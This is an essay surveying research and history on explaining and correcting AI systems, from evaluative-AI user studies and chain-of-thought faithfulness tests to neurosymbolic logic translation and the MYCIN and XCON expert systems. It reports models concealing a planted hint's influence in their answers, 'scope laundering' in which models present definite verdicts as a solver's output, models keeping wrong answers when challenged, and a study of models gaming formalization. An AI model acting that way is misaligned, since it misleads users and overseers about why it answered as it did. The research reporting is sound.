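Kornowicz found no benefit from evaluative AI. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 personal details to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The four were drawn from a pool of 20 individuals, 15 of whom the model classified correctly. People with evaluative AI had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences were not significant (p = 0.154). Participants had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% opened both sides every time. Four cases may also have been too few for them to learn how to use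 evaluative AI.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people in Germany to look through a simulated social media feed and report two illegal posts under the right legal provision, such as the one on hate speech. One group had no help. Another saw a provision suggested by an AI assistant, with the assistant's reasons. The third saw a language model's arguments for and against several provisions. For each person with help, the assistant was right about one post and wrong about the other.

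When the assistant was wrong, 74% of people with evaluative AI still chose the right provision, compared with 46% of people who saw a suggestion. The difference was greatest when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one. When the assistant was right, 82% of people with evaluative AI chose correctly, compared with 87% of those who saw a suggestion. This difference was not significant, but the researchers could not rule it out. If it is real, people would get more reports right with evaluative AI only when the assistant was right less than about 86% of the time. Decisions also took longer with evaluative AI, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

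People's reasoning did not improve along with their choices. Two trained coders rated the explanations people wrote for their reports, and the three groups did equally well. Evaluative AI also did not make people more restrained. When the assistant favoured a provision that was too broad, 92% of people with evaluative AI asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw a suggestion, though this difference was not significant.

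### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Accuracy can conceal a change in the kind of mistake people make. Imagine two investigators who compare suspects with evidence, half of which really match. One recognises 60% of the true matches and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones. The other recognises 80% and wrongly accepts 40%. Both are right 70% of the time, but the second one accuses twice as many innocent people. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell the two apart from the amount of evidence they require. With *H* for the share of true matches accepted, *F* for the share of false ones, and *Z* for the function that converts a share into standard deviations, the threshold is:

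$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

The first investigator has a threshold of 0.29 and the second −0.29, although their ability is identical.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied this to a word puzzle in which 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people with no help, people with recommendations and people who could only explore the evidence. But recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with explanations. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no help. People who knew more about the task did better at it, but their thresholds moved just as much.

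Whether the lower threshold is a bias depends on the task. People without recommendations were cautious and missed real themes more often than they accepted false ones, so the recommendations may have partly corrected this caution. In a criminal investigation, where a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation, a lower threshold would be dangerous. People spent 48.5 seconds per puzzle when exploring the evidence, compared with 28.9 when given only a recommendation.

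In all of these tests of evaluative AI, the evidence came from statistical models or language models, not symbolic reasoning. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building evaluative AI on formal argumentation, the theory behind Michael's phone assistant, so that a user could contest any argument for or against a hypothesis. So far this is only a research proposal.

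### Advice only where it should help

Another way to reduce bad advice is to advise less often. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents TeamRules, a program that learns if-then rules for advising a particular person. The person decides first. If a rule gives the other answer, TeamRules estimates whether the disagreement is worth raising.

Three numbers determine this: the chance *q* that the advice is right, the chance *p* that the person will accept it, and the cost α of the time spent on the disagreement, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. When all errors are equally serious, the expected gain from advising is:

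$$p(2q-1) - \alpha$$

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has no heart disease, but a rule puts the chance of it at 80%. If the doctor is 50% likely to accept the advice and α is 0.1, the gain is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2, so TeamRules gives the advice. If the chance of disease were 55%, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, and TeamRules would not give it.

TeamRules needs practice cases to learn how often the person is right, how confident they are and when they accept advice. It starts with no rules, then repeatedly adds, removes or replaces one and checks whether the person and system together would do better on the training cases. A generally accurate rule is of little use if the person already does well on the cases it covers. Each piece of advice comes with its rule and a confidence figure, which is the rule's accuracy on the training cases it covers.

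Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on data about heart disease, loans and staff who leave their jobs. In one test, a simulated heart specialist was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident about both. Most patients were men, but about 65% of TeamRules' advice concerned women. The specialist accepted this advice about women nearly twice as often as advice about women from a standard rule-based adviser, which was trained only for accuracy and commented on every case. The standard adviser did more harm than good once the researchers counted the time it took up.

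In another case, the researchers treated a missed disease as three times as bad as a false alarm. TeamRules corrected 71% of the diagnoses that the specialist would have missed in younger patients, compared with 49% for the standard adviser. It also caused so many false alarms that total errors rose by 18%. That trade-off was reasonable under the researchers' weighting, but a hospital that chose its weighting badly would get worse decisions even from a system that worked as designed.

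These results come from simulations. The simulated specialists accepted or rejected advice based on their own confidence and the adviser's, the same two factors TeamRules uses to predict acceptance. Real doctors may respond to the content of a rule, or change their habits once they know the system models their behavior.

People can follow the rules TeamRules shows them, but not how it decides whether to show them. It estimates the chance that advice is right with boosted trees, an opaque model, and combines this with its prediction of how the person will react. If there is an 80% chance that the doctor is wrong but only a 10% chance that the doctor will listen, the expected gain is 0.06. This is less than the cost of 0.1, so the system gives no advice, and the doctor could mistake its silence for agreement.

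## Can language models explain themselves and take advice?

TEIRESIAS, ripple-down rules and Michael's phone assistant accept advice only in terms that a programmer has already defined. A large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, has no such limit. Anyone can ask it why it gave an answer, or tell it in a sentence what to do differently. McCarthy expected a program to need a store of explicit statements before people could improve it this way. Language models give reasons and accept corrections fluently without one, but it is less clear whether those reasons are what led to their answers or whether the corrections last.

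### Does the written reasoning match the real reasons?

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads up to the answer. It looks like MYCIN's trace, but an inference engine records the rules it applies, whereas a language model generates its steps as it generates any other text. The steps can therefore leave out something that affected the answer, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did.

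Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

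Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. The training method mattered more than the model's size. The acknowledgment rate was relatively low, at 53.9%, when the hint was someone's suggestion.

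The figures are approximate. When Young scored the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is still much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models.

Many of these models keep their "thinking" separate from the answer they give the user. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it in their answers. A keyword match shows that a text mentions the hint, but not that it gives the hint as a reason. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually learn nothing about the hint.

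Planted hints are artificial, and a model might mention one without using it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity at the point where it stated a step with activity from a version of the problem in which that step came out differently. If the final answer changed to match, it had depended on that step. This happened more reliably in the more capable of the two models tested. In the weaker one, the written steps stopped affecting the answer as the problems got harder. The usual test, which edits the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, made both models look more faithful than they were.

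A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model's stated reasoning produced it, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. This matters in medicine, where evaluators tend to grade explanations against a checklist. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give a complete and correct argument that played no part in its diagnosis. To find out whether the argument played a part, researchers have to alter the reasoning, for instance by deleting one step at a time.

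People can also test an explanation by changing the question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names "max" and "min" had evidently misled it.

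Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked a second model to predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour. Three tools that read a network's internal activity did not improve the predictions. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Training a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of question.

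*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped a second model predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. This was true for every model the researchers evaluated. An explanation can be informative even if it omits a cause, but anyone who needs the real reason for an important decision has to check the explanation.

### Do corrections last?

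When a pathologist adds a rule to a ripple-down system, the rule stays there for years. A correction typed into a chat with a language model only becomes part of the conversation, which the model processes again for each reply, and it may give an old instruction a different weight each time.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly language models stop following instructions during a conversation. They collected instructions about form and style, such as a ban on pronouns, from real chats and gave them to 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. Another language model judged whether each reply followed the instructions.

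| Instructions | Average fall in obedience, first turn to last | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Part of the fall in the last row is unavoidable, because the final reply has to satisfy three instructions and the first reply only one. But after receiving all three one at a time, models also did worse than when they received them together. This pattern matters most because people usually give advice one piece at a time, as they notice mistakes. When a user replaced an instruction with a new one, obedience returned to its starting level and then faded faster than before. The best model in the test was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, so the strongest current models may follow instructions for longer.

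Models can also resist correction. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), simulated users challenged models' answers. On answerable questions, the GPT model kept about 72% of its wrong answers, and Claude kept 57% to 59% of its own. When Claude changed a wrong answer, it was at least as likely to switch to another wrong answer as to the right one. Both models almost always kept their correct answers. A challenge is weaker than advice because it need not identify the error, but it is often all that a user who doesn't know the right answer can offer.

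One remedy is to store corrections outside the conversation. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes an academic search tool that saves each correction and inserts it into every later prompt, with an instruction to use the corrected wording. A person can inspect the saved corrections, as in a knowledge base, but there is no inference engine, so there is no guarantee that the model will apply them.

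Stored notes can also preserve bad advice. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested assistants that carry notes, including users' false claims, from one chat to the next. With one assistant, later chats went wrong 35.3% of the time. Editing the notes for two turns cut this to 29.9% and worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Giving the assistant a firm instruction before it wrote its notes worked about as well as editing them.

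A correction would be more secure if it were written as a rule. *A Coachable Parser of Natural Language Advice* (Ioannou and Michael, 2024) presents a program that turns conditional advice in English into logic. People can read its translation rules and improve them by coaching. Most recent systems use a language model for the translation instead.

### From text to logic and back

A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to explicit symbolic reasoning. In the kind that uses a language model as translator, the work has three steps:

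1. The model turns the rules and the facts of the case into logic.
2. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, derives the answer and keeps the proof.
3. The model, or a set of templates, puts the proof back into words.

Suppose a council has this rule: "A low-income household that includes a child or a pensioner is eligible for the heating grant, unless its landlord provides free heating." The exception applies to both kinds of household. Rosa's household has a low income, a child and free heating from the landlord, so it is not eligible.

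A prompt in *Not What You Meant* (2026) tells models how to translate such sentences. "P unless Q" becomes a rule that concludes P if its conditions hold and there is no evidence for Q. The council's rule needs two of these, one for children and one for pensioners:

```
eligible(H) :- low_income(H), child(H), not free_heating(H).
eligible(H) :- low_income(H), pensioner(H), not free_heating(H).
```

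For Rosa, the first rule fails because of the free heating, and the second because there is no pensioner. Now suppose the model reads "unless" as applying only to pensioners and writes the first rule like this:

```
eligible(H) :- low_income(H), child(H).
```

The solver now proves that Rosa's household is eligible. In words, the proof is "The household is eligible because it has a low income and includes a child." Both facts are true and the step is valid. The explanation is easy to follow, faithful to the solver's reasoning and quite persuasive, but the decision is wrong. The explanation doesn't mention heating, so a caseworker who reads nothing else has no reason to suspect a mistake. To find it, someone has to compare the translated rules with the council's wording.

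*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) treats valid proof and faithful translation as independent, and lists many ways for translation to fail. A model may drop a "not", reverse an "if", or give a condition the wrong scope, as here. The researchers also looked for models that distorted a translation to make a proof succeed, and found this rare. Trivial differences in wording can also cause errors. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) notes that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated words. If the council's rule uses `child` and the facts of a case use `children`, the solver will find no child and may reject a family that qualifies.

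*NL2LOGIC* (2026) warns about translations that contradict themselves. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver could prove both that Rosa is eligible and that she is not. A system should check that the premises are consistent before relying on a proof.

The hybrid removes one source of error. Real regulations often have exceptions to exceptions, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading language models make mistakes when they evaluate these themselves. A solver evaluates them correctly as the formula states them, but somebody still has to confirm that the formula matches the legislation. Once a person corrects the rule about free heating, the solver will apply it the same way to every later household, which an instruction in a chat cannot ensure.

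### How accurate are the translations?

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested three small models that are cheap to run. Between 66.1% and 73.6% of their translations into logic were correct on three standard sets of artificial reasoning problems, but only 23.1% were correct on a new set of longer sentences, each with seven to ten properties or relations. About 43% of the translations of these longer sentences were not well-formed logic. A better method, *NL2LOGIC*, guides the model with a tree that represents the formula's structure, which almost eliminates malformed output and improves the accuracy of the meaning by 30%.

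Clark and Katz built a checker that analyses each English sentence with a grammar linguists wrote by hand, rather than with a language model, and derives the meanings the sentence could have. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. On a set of problems called ProofWriter, the reasoning program answered about 90% of the questions using unchecked translations, and 85.2% of its answers were right. When every sentence had to have a verified translation, it answered only 25.5% of the questions but got them all right. With the same requirement on another set, RuleTaker, it answered 70.2%, again without an error.

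This is a good tradeoff when a wrong answer is worse than none and people handle the remaining cases. The checker can show only that a formula matches a possible meaning of the sentence. For example, it accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", a reading that the grammar permits but hardly anyone would intend. Someone also has to set up naming conventions for each new subject.

Legal language is harder than these puzzles. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 610 examples based on real confidentiality agreements. The models had to judge whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it or did neither. They did this in three ways: by answering directly, by translating the text into logic and stating what a solver would conclude, and by translating it for a real solver to run. Always choosing the most common answer would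 have been right 48% of the time.

| Model | Answers directly | Reports a solver's verdict | Real solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Only Claude did better with a real solver than by answering directly, and even Claude scored lower with the real solver than when it merely reported a solver's verdict. Part of the trouble for the other models was code that still didn't work after three rounds of repair, which affected 28.7% of Llama's cases. Models also invented premises. When translating a clause that required returning materials on request, one model added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause didn't contain.

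The opposite problem was missing assumptions. One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would take that to include speech, but a solver needs a premise saying that speech is a form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues had relabelled the examples by strict logical standards, under which this inference counts as open. They changed 71 of the 400 examples they reviewed from "follows" to "open" for reasons like this. A solver can therefore give an answer that is correct by the test's standard but that few lawyers would accept.

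The middle column needs the most caution. All five models sometimes reported a definite verdict as though a solver had produced it, when the solver had left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid inputs are excluded. Claude's 83% is impressive, but it isn't backed by proof. A user who wants the benefit of a solver has to see its output directly rather than rely on the model's report.

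### NEURON

A system can be neurosymbolic without reasoning by rules. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predict whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. They started with four opaque models that used 18 items such as age, heart rate and urine output. They then added information from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. This information consisted of a count of the categories that applied to the patient and 32 numbers summarising where the patient's conditions sit in the hierarchy.

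The additions raised the models' AUC consistently but modestly, from a range of 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The model with the highest AUC flagged only 18% of the patients who died, down from 20% before the additions.

To explain a prediction, NEURON uses SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed. A language model then combines these estimates with the patient's notes and a list of clinical thresholds to write a short narrative. A second language model gave the narratives an average score of 0.807 out of 1, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP results alone. Nearly all of the difference came from the scores for plausibility, usefulness and helping a reader make sense of the case. The faithfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

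No clinician took part in this evaluation, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to survey clinicians next. High ratings from a language model are weak evidence, as the trial of model-written lessons on circuits showed. The narratives also contained invented details. In some of them, a smaller model wrote that a patient was receiving two heart drugs, dobutamine and dopamine, when the patient was getting neither.

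People can read the vocabulary, but the model uses it as 32 numbers that have no medical meaning of their own, so the explanation merges them into a single factor.

### What a readable part leaves unexplained

Even when a system reasons by rules, its proof begins with symbols that a neural network supplied. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) state in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. The proof about Rosa's household cannot show why the model dropped the exception, just as the Covid decision tree could not show why its network had scored the clouding so low.

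The network may also have learned the wrong meaning for a symbol. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system with a rule to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. During training, the system learns only from whether it stopped when it should. It could learn to label pedestrians as red lights, because both labels lead to the same correct decision. Its explanation, "I stopped because the light was red", would match the rule it applied but be false about the street. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians. Researchers call this kind of mislabeling a reasoning shortcut, and tests that check only the final decisions will not find it.

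People can find and correct wrong symbols if they can see them. For example, they can compare the label "red light" with the camera image, correct it if it is wrong and rerun the rules. They can also compare a rule translated from text with the original wording. Both checks take time and need a person who knows what the symbol is supposed to mean.

### Three views of what symbols are for

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants symbols to take part in the reasoning. Yang's example is a company's AI agent that handles refunds. At several points, the agent's computation would have to pass through a readable value, such as the refund amount. A person or a rule could inspect that value and change it before any money left the company. All later computation would depend on the value, so the correction would be sure to take effect. Correcting a chain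 of thought may have no effect, because the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produce its answer.

Yang doesn't want the whole network to be readable. Networks represent many more concepts than their internal activity has dimensions, so forcing each dimension to stand for one concept would waste most of that capacity. Yang also admits that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's. The Cyc project has worked on a general one since the 1980s without reaching that breadth, and most existing hybrids follow a fixed procedure for a single task.

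*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* similarly proposes that people question and revise neural networks in formal logic, arguing that ordinary language is too ambiguous. "Every student read a book" may mean the same book or different ones, and a logical formula has to specify which. But a person or model still has to choose the meaning when translating the sentence into logic, and the studies of translation show that this choice is often wrong.

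Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects symbols to matter less inside machines and more between machines and people. Sun starts from the premise that every model simplifies the world and that explicit reasoning makes up for what the model leaves out. A driver cannot track every vehicle at a junction, so a traffic light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that shared detailed information could manage without the light, but pedestrians, traffic engineers and regulators would still need it because human memory and attention are limited.

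In Sun's view, such symbols "need not mirror the internal computation". This position is easier to put into practice than Yang's, but it is also open to Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because an interface that differs from the computation can mislead the people who rely on it if the system doesn't behave as the symbols indicate.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) is about human minds. In the 1980s the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must be symbolic, because anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Neural networks of the time could not guarantee this. Griffiths and colleagues reply that modern networks combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples, all of which researchers once took as signs of symbols.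 About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure not found in its training data.

They acknowledge that a change of capital letters or tone can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and that language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. They also see a continuing role for symbols. Networks acquire these abilities from text and code that people produced with symbolic systems, and logic and grammar remain good descriptions of the problems minds have to solve, even if neither brains nor networks solve them by manipulating symbols.

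If Griffiths and colleagues are right, one of the oldest arguments for symbolic systems, that only they could reason flexibly, no longer holds. But a network that combines ideas as people do is no easier to inspect than a brain, so the case for symbols now rests on what people need to check and correct a machine. Yang and Sun disagree about where the symbols have to be for that. A device that Marra and colleagues call a shield falls between Yang's and Sun's positions. The neural network makes the decision by any method, and a symbolic rule then blocks any decision that breaks it. The council could let a language model read applications and propose awards, and have a solver stop any payment to a household with free heating. The rule would control the outcome without explaining the model's reasoning, and it would still depend on somebody having translated "unless" correctly.

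## Why did most expert systems fall out of use?

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s fell out of use more because their rules took so much work to write and keep correct than because their advice was bad. MYCIN is the puzzling case, because it did as well as specialists in a blinded test but never entered routine care.

### MYCIN against the specialists

In the test described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each used the same written summaries to choose drugs for every case. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had actually received.

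Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it was equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
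|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it was level with the specialists. In the three cases where it did not win a majority of the raters, it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of them wanted two drugs. The hospital's doctors also missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

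The test covered only ten cases. It began with a tidy summary and ended with a prescription, so it could not show whether a busy doctor would use the program or whether patients would do better.

### Why no ward used it

The team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978, a year before the results came out in a medical journal. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, gives the reasons.

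Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in each consultation, and the number grew as the team added knowledge to the program. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but nobody had connected the machines. Doctors could not enter the important facts at the start and had to wait for the relevant questions to come up. Most would rather have phoned a specialist. The program also covered only two kinds of infection and ran only on expensive research computers.

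The team had also misjudged its users. Physicians at a teaching hospital may not have needed the help and did not want it, so the researchers ended up designing for doctors elsewhere whom they seldom met. The project also had trouble getting money, because medical funders wanted a finished product and thought that copying sentences out of textbooks would supply the expertise. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer science side of the project found new funding.

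None of these reasons concerns the quality of the advice, and only one concerns the explanations, which the team thought were too narrow and inflexible to let a physician see quickly why MYCIN reasoned as it did. A survey had confirmed the team's view that physicians would not accept a program that could not explain itself, but MYCIN's ability to explain itself was not enough to get it accepted. The team had believed that a good program that met a real need would spread by itself, a belief the chapter calls "naive".

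### Getting the knowledge out of experts

*Knowledge engineering* means turning what an expert knows into a form a program can use. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it the critical bottleneck in building expert systems and divides it into three stages: choosing the concepts, writing the rules, and refining them after seeing the program's mistakes. TEIRESIAS, which let an expert correct MYCIN directly, helped with the third stage. But the team's attempts to do without knowledge engineers mostly failed, because experts in more complex subjects seemed to have less time.

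Writing the rules was even harder when experts used different concepts. The team had no tool for reconciling the concepts and put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. It also considered having a program read simplified journal articles, but decided that simplifying an article would take as much thought as writing the rules.

The best record of how much knowledge an expert leaves out comes from a program that configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers, so nearly every order was different. Someone had to check that the parts would work together, add whatever was missing and draw a plan for the roughly 90 components. After conventional programs had failed at this, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program called R1, which Digital renamed XCON.

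McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that after three months' work the prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed it held half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Experts supplied this knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake. At one point they wrongly swore they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the job.

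### XCON's growing rule book

In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's plans for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details finer than human configurers dealt with. Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980 and expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but from May to December factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about a part, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as typed, and mistaken complaints. On those figures, the first three groups, all faults in XCON's own knowledge, affected roughly a quarter of orders. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny part of what customers could ask for.

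By the end of 1980, Digital had 12 people looking after the program. Five of them maintained the rules, and each needed about three months to become proficient in the language. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, reports that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

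| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The last figure comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, who add that about half the rules, some 3,100, changed every year, or about 12 each working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

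XCON was still worth having. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it configured almost every computer Digital sold and saved the company $25 million a year. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the system's accuracy at 95–98% after 80,000 orders. A manufacturer that saves that much can pay a permanent staff to keep the rules current, but a hospital department that needs advice on one kind of infection probably can't.

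### Why each change gets harder

Rules were supposed to prevent this. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, warned that when a programmer builds an expert's judgement into a program by hand, the program becomes nearly impossible to keep consistent as it grows. Separate rules seemed to solve the problem, since anyone could add one without changing the rest. McDermott found that this was true of XCON at first. In 1980, two large new abilities were added with almost no change to the existing rules.

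Maintenance is difficult because a new rule can change what an old one does without changing its wording. When two of XCON's rules fitted a situation, and one used all the facts that the other used and some more, the program ran the more specific one first. Suppose a library program works this way and has the rule "If someone has reserved the book, refuse to renew it." A librarian adds "If someone has reserved the book and the borrower is housebound, renew it." The old rule no longer decides requests from housebound borrowers. To know when any rule will run, a maintainer has to know about every more specific rule that might run first. XCON's designers limited the problem by grouping rules by task, but its 6,200 rules could still interact in unexpected ways.

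MYCIN's certainty factors caused a less visible version of this. The program ignored any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or below, and its authors sometimes set the strengths of rules with that threshold in mind. Two rules for *Streptococcus* with strengths of 0.1 combine to give 0.19, just below the threshold. If a later author adds a third rule of 0.1, the total rises to 0.27 and the program adds *Streptococcus* to its list of suspected organisms. Each rule is reasonable, but nothing in the rules records that the first two were meant to stay below the threshold.

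Changing the underlying categories takes even more work. *Additional Knowledge Structures* describes the tree of object types, such as patient, culture and organism, that rules in MYCIN-style systems depend on. Anyone who reorganises the tree has to restructure the whole knowledge base, and MYCIN's tree was reorganised at least three times.

Periodic rewriting helps. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in 1980, they eliminated about 150 rules through removing duplication and simplifying alone. The work took four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected, and he predicted that R1 would need rewriting again. Ripple-down rules avoid some of this work by tying each exception to the case that prompted it.

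Another answer is to state facts about products separately from the procedure that uses them. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, did this at AT&T, where some telephone equipment changed almost as fast as Digital's computers. They thought XCON's most serious drawback had been its upkeep, as its subject had become too complex for one maintainer. Their system, PROSE, described each product in a restricted logical language, which let it detect many contradictions automatically. Product experts could read the descriptions with a little help, and often corrected misunderstandings when they sat in on reviews. AT&T's staff had needed one to two weeks to get a specification to the factory by hand, while PROSE could deliver a valid order at the push of a button. But its builders still depended on people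 who understood the products, and they did not control when the products changed.

### Brittleness and Cyc

Expert systems were also *brittle*, meaning they failed abruptly outside the subject their rules covered. John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing connected that rule with the source of the culture. A doctor would not make this mistake by accident, but the team admitted that MYCIN had no protection against malicious or ignorant users. They also admitted that people without medical training, including one of the book's authors, had found similar bugs.

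The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought the solution was to write down the common sense that specialists take for granted. He started the Cyc project in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023. Its staff entered statements about everyday life by hand, in formal logic, and Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Yuxi Liu's history, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), estimates that the project produced about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

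That is less than $7 an assertion, which seems cheap. But nobody could say how many assertions would be enough, and Cyc never reached the point where it could take over its own learning. The company that grew out of the project found some paying customers for particular tasks. Still, the results of four decades of work on Cyc are discouraging for the idea that people can remove brittleness by writing down more knowledge.

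### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist known for work on reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually, a more general method outperforms these programs by using much more computation to search through possibilities or learn from data. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

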